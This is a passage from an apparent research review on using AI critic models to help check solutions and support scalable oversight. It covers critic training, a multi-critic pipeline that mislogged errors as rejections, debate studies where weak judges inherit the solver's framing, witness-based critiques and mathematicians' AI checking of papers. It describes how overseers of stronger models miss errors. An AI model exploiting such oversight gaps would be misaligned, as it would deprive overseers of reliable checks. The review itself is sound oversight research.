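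Neither result is conclusive. *RL Tango* trained its critic with reinforcement learning and PRIME did not, so the critics differed in more than format. *RL Tango* also always rewarded the solver for matching the known answer and reduced the weight on the critic's step judgments from 10% to 0.1%, which limited the harm a bad critic could do.

Keeping the critic up to date may matter more than its format. In a smaller *RL Tango* experiment, a solver trained with a critic that never changed was less accurate than one trained without any critic. A program or a verdict-only critic is the safer choice when it can compare the final answer with a known one. For proofs, where verdict-only critics have been unreliable, the best evidence supports a generative critic that developers keep retraining.

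### When the checking system fails

A critic's verdicts can also guide a solver during a search, without any training. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes what went wrong when agents worked on an open problem about error-correcting codes. The question was how large a share of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost, and the known bounds were 3/5 and 2/3. The system's three runs took 186 hours in total and cost $5,694. Its critics were general models that the researchers had not trained for judging.

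Three critics (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all had to approve a claimed proof. Twelve attempts reached this check, and none passed. In ten of them, the Claude critic returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system recorded in the same way as an ordinary rejection. Those ten attempts would have failed even if they had been correct. The same fault in a GRPO training run would give every solution a reward of 0, so the solver would learn nothing.

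The Gemini critic approved three attempts that the GPT critic rejected, all of which claimed that the answer was exactly 2/3. With only the Gemini critic, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert reviewed these attempts, but three claimed solutions to an open problem are a good reason to require a second critic.

The system also saved useful results from both proofs and critiques in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from critiques of rejected proofs. One critique corrected a proof's arithmetic, showing that its equations gave 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that it depended on a rejected argument. About 12% of the library's answers to the agents cited at least one result from a critique. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led any agent astray. They recommend that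 systems record a missing verdict separately from a rejection and label results that come from critiques.

### What theory proves about the two kinds of error

Requiring several approvals reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for a critic that judges solutions step by step, receives the correct verdict after each of its own, and learns from it. The theory assumes that a known set of candidate critics contains a perfect one, and it counts mistakes on the worst possible sequence of solutions.

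Suppose there are 1,000 possible steps and exactly one is invalid. A critic that must never accept an invalid step has to reject each new step until it learns that the step is valid, so it could make 999 false rejections. A critic that is allowed one false acceptance can accept every step until it learns which one is invalid, so it makes only one mistake.

For a set of n candidates and a limit of k false acceptances, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which

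C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million candidates, this gives:

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Balcan and colleagues also define a measure that gives the exact worst-case number of mistakes for any set of candidates. Some sets are much easier than the table suggests. In the 1,000-step example, allowing one false acceptance limits the total to one mistake.

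They then show how a learned critic can improve a weak solver. If a proof has 20 steps and the solver gets each one right half the time, it completes a correct proof about once in a million attempts. If a perfect critic checks each step and the solver retries the rejected ones, it needs about 40 single-step attempts on average. With a learned critic, false acceptances put errors into the finished proof, while false rejections mostly cause retries or make the system give up. This is a reason to limit false acceptances more strictly than false rejections, though the table shows that ruling them out completely can have serious drawbacks.

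The theory requires an expert to supply correct verdicts during training, which is difficult for research-level proofs. A set of correct solutions to each training problem can sometimes replace the expert. Balcan and colleagues prove that a critic trained only on records of an expert checking the solver can have a much higher false-acceptance rate than one trained on the solutions that its own verdicts lead to. One wrong rejection can lead the solver to a different argument with an error that almost never appears in the expert's records.

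## Critics as help for overseers who cannot solve the problem themselves

Scalable oversight means supervising work that the supervisor could not do, or fully check, alone. Most methods for training critics depend on known answers or expert judgments, and both become scarce as problems get harder. Checking is already a burden for mathematicians. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* that AI-written proofs had given them a lot of extra work.

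A critic could reduce the overseer's task to reading a few objections to a long proof and deciding whether each one is right, instead of deciding whether the whole proof is valid.

### The case for critics

For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The critic finds flaws that the overseer would miss.
2. The critic reports the flaws it finds.
3. It is easier to check a reported flaw than to find one.
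4. The overseer rejects false reports.
5. A solution is more likely to be correct if the critic reports nothing.

An overseer needs the last premise to rely on a solution, because a critic has no flaws to report when the solution is correct. Rejecting bad solutions does not require that premise.

A verdict-only critic can serve the first premise, and a high score from it can support the last, but it can't serve the other three because it gives the overseer no objection to check. The overseer has to trust the error rates that developers measured on problems with known answers, and those problems may be much easier than the one at hand.

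OpenAI's earlier experiments only partly support the first premise. Critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries and ordinary code, which they could have checked without help, but didn't clearly help them judge solutions to hard competition problems. The gap between a model's scores and its critiques in the 2022 summary study is a reason to doubt the second premise.

### Advice from a weaker model

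Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask much less of the critic. Their critic is smaller than the solver and only has to suggest a useful direction for revision, such as adding a missing condition or checking a boundary case. It doesn't have to give a verdict or identify the error. The solver then reads the problem, its own answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.

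The researchers first tried this without any training. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model advised a 14-billion-parameter one on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B advised Qwen3-8B:

| Test | One answer, alone | One answer, revised | Any of 16 right, alone | Any of 16 right, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
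| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critic in the last row solved only 40% of the AIME problems itself, so a model can apparently help a solver much better than itself, but the gain for a single answer is only two problems out of 60. In the two right-hand columns, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right, which helps only someone who can recognize the right one. An overseer who can't would get the single-answer gains, which are small in science and mathematics.

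Jin and colleagues didn't test whether the solver would have improved as much by revising its answer without a critique, but another of their experiments suggests that it might have on IFEval. They took one critique per problem and reused it for all 16 answers. On GPQA Diamond, at least one revised answer was right 92.4% of the time when they chose critiques that had already turned a wrong answer into a right one. With critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure was 83.3%, slightly below the result with no critique. On IFEval, the two figures were 90.9% and 88.0%, both far above the 77.8% without revision. Since most of the IFEval gain remained even with harmful critiques, much of it may come from making a second attempt.

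The researchers then trained the solver to write such improved answers without needing a critique. For each question, the solver writes eight answers, the critic comments on each, and the solver revises. A critique stays in the training data only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The solver, when it can see the critique, then acts as a teacher for the same solver without it. Training minimizes

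Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t))

Here x is the question, f is the critique, y_<t is the original answer up to token t, and π gives the probabilities of the next token. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. After each round, the critic comments on the solver's new mistakes.

On IFEval, the solver's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter solver advised by a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak is about five questions above the starting point, and the researchers selected it using the same 121 questions.

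The method also depends on known answers, because the filter uses them to identify correct revisions. Without known answers, a developer would have to find another way to discard misleading critiques. Even if the critiques improve the solver's work, the overseer still doesn't know whether a particular answer is right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model, acting as the overseer, reach the right verdict on a stronger model's answer. The stronger model answered a problem. The same model also acted as the critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer and giving its reasons. After both sides had argued, the weaker model, called the judge, decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer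 and there was no critic. The critics were general models given a prompt, with no special training for the role.

The tasks were 976 programming problems, where hidden tests showed which answers were correct, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids. The score is the average of the judge's F1 for correct answers and its F1 for incorrect ones. In a sample of the judges' right verdicts, the study also measured how often the judge had done some checking of its own:

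| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
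| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It has to be better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the other two. With only five pairings, the study can't show which condition matters more, or rule out that more capable models simply do better.

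An experiment that changed only the judge gives better evidence for the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge, the gain from the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge was about as accurate as the smaller one when both had a critic, but much more accurate without one. The original gain also depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt cut it to 7.3 points.

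Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added almost nothing. Extra argument alone did not help either. On the programming problems, a second consultant who also wrote and defended an answer made no clear difference for one judge and made the other worse. So an overseer could ask for one independent critique and skip the debate.

### How the judges used the critiques

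Elasky and colleagues sorted the judges' reasoning into four kinds:

- **Verification:** The judge does its own work, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample.
- **Shortcut:** The judge repeats a claim or defers to the other models without checking.
- **Frame inheritance:** The judge accepts the solver's account of the problem and checks the answer only against that account.
- **Rationalization:** The judge constructs an argument for a wrong verdict.

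On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of false acceptances involved frame inheritance. The two judges that gained nothing from a critic mostly took shortcuts when they accepted wrong programs. False rejections usually came with a detailed but mistaken argument.

Judges sometimes correctly rejected an answer without finding what was wrong with it. The reviewers called 30% to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, because this judge, the weakest, had not done the work to justify them. Such a judge could easily accept the next wrong answer. The reviewers were copies of Claude Opus and no person checked their labels, so the large differences between judges are more reliable than the exact percentages.

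In one programming problem, a critic's objection helped a judge find a bug. The program had to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge tested three nodes and a total of 3. The program tried to construct this tree, even though the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5.

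In another problem, the program printed 4 when n was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified this case, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The gpt-oss-20b judge replied incorrectly that the code had a special rule for n = 0 and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. The judge could have checked the objection with a few lines of arithmetic, but it did not.

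Judges can also report errors that don't exist. In one case, the solver and the critic were both right that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it because of a bug that the previous line of code prevented.

### What the critic's approval was worth

The study's published figures also show how much an overseer could learn from the critic's agreement, which is the closest thing here to a critic that reports nothing:

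| Critic | Wrong answers it approved | Objections that were false | Correct share of all answers | Correct share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 22% | 3% | 63% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 51% | 8% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 27% | 15% | 74% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b, code | 53% | 17% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 37% | 33% | 65% | 81% |

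Approval was therefore evidence of correctness for every critic, but its strength varied a lot. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by

(1 − false-rejection rate) / false-acceptance rate

This factor is about 4.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Calculating it requires knowing how many wrong answers the critic approves, which is unknown for problems that nobody can solve.

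The critics' missed errors were a larger problem than their false objections. In all five pairings, the judge rejected correct answers no more often with a critic than in the consultancy condition. When critics approved a wrong answer, they had usually accepted the solver's framing, and the judges then tended to approve the answer too. In the Gemini pairing, the critic and the judge each approved a wrong answer in 8.3% of all cases.

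Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main results because pilot debates showed that final answers were a poor test of the reasoning. In one pilot, a solver answered 300 to a problem about sharing candy among 25 students, and the critic called the derivation sound, but the official answer was different. In another, the final answer was right but depended on an unproved claim about which sequence was optimal, and the critic did not challenge the claim.

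### Critiques with a witness

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* requires witnesses, such as counterexamples, that let an overseer confirm an error by reading only the relevant part of the solution. The overseer can rule "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved", and the method assumes that the overseer never upholds a bad witness.

A confirmed witness settles only the claim it concerns. The 3-by-6 rectangle, for example, shows that a step in the rectangle solution is false, but the final answer was still right.

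Failing to find a witness proves much less. Suppose a solver claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic that tries only the values from 0 to 39 will find only primes and report nothing, but at n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41². Even an exhaustive search for counterexamples can't certify a proof, because a true theorem has no counterexamples even if the proof given for it is invalid.

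The method also allows "obscurity" critiques to deal with missing arguments. These identify a gap, such as a major claim without a justification, that prevents the overseer from checking the answer in a reasonable time. An upheld obscurity critique counts against the solver even if the answer is correct.

In the paper's experiment, eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered each other's. The model that wrote each question then accepted or criticized the answers, and other models judged the critiques. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of about 620 claims of error and rejected ten. People ruled on the other 44. Including trial runs, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. These were mostly claims on which the judges had disagreed, so an ordinary claim is probably quicker to check.

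The paper argues that weak models can judge critiques of work they could not do. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched those of GPT-5.4, which served as ground truth, 95.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the claims of error were true, and a judge that upheld every one would have agreed with GPT-5.4 at least 91% of the time. GPT-3.5 also made at least one bizarre mistake. A solver had confused two measures of an operator's size and admitted it when challenged. The other judges upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 rejected it because the solver had conceded the error.

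The experiment also gives some idea of how many errors no critic exposed. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 pairs, or 4.2%, contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers by the four strongest models. The low rate for the strongest models is encouraging, but they may have made the same mistakes, and this test cannot detect wrong answers that agree.

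### What mathematicians found in autumn 2026

Mathematicians have begun using AI to check their own work and published papers. They have used general models, not separately trained critics, and most of the evidence is informal.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five turned out to be real. In a 2023 paper he had co-written, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described some of the functions incorrectly, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other reports were counterexamples to published theorems.

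His experience supports the premise that reported flaws are easier to check than to find. If someone shows him that a lemma fails for n = 2, he can confirm it in minutes, while checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. But he chose the papers himself, five reports are too few to estimate how often the AI raises false alarms, and he doesn't know how many mistakes it missed. He warns that a paper may still contain mistakes even if the AI finds none.

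A larger study searched only for counterexamples. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger summarizes work he did with colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from recent papers and looked for explicit counterexamples, which the team then had verified and sorted by severity:

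| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Most papers in the earlier group had at least a technical counterexample, but few had a serious one. The search could not find faulty proofs of true theorems, so considerably more papers may contain invalid arguments.

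The mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* how he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent.

The drop in serious errors in the MathArena study is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only two papers in the later group had a major error, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments. If that partly explains the drop, a clean report on a new paper is weaker evidence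 that the paper is correct than a clean report on an old one.
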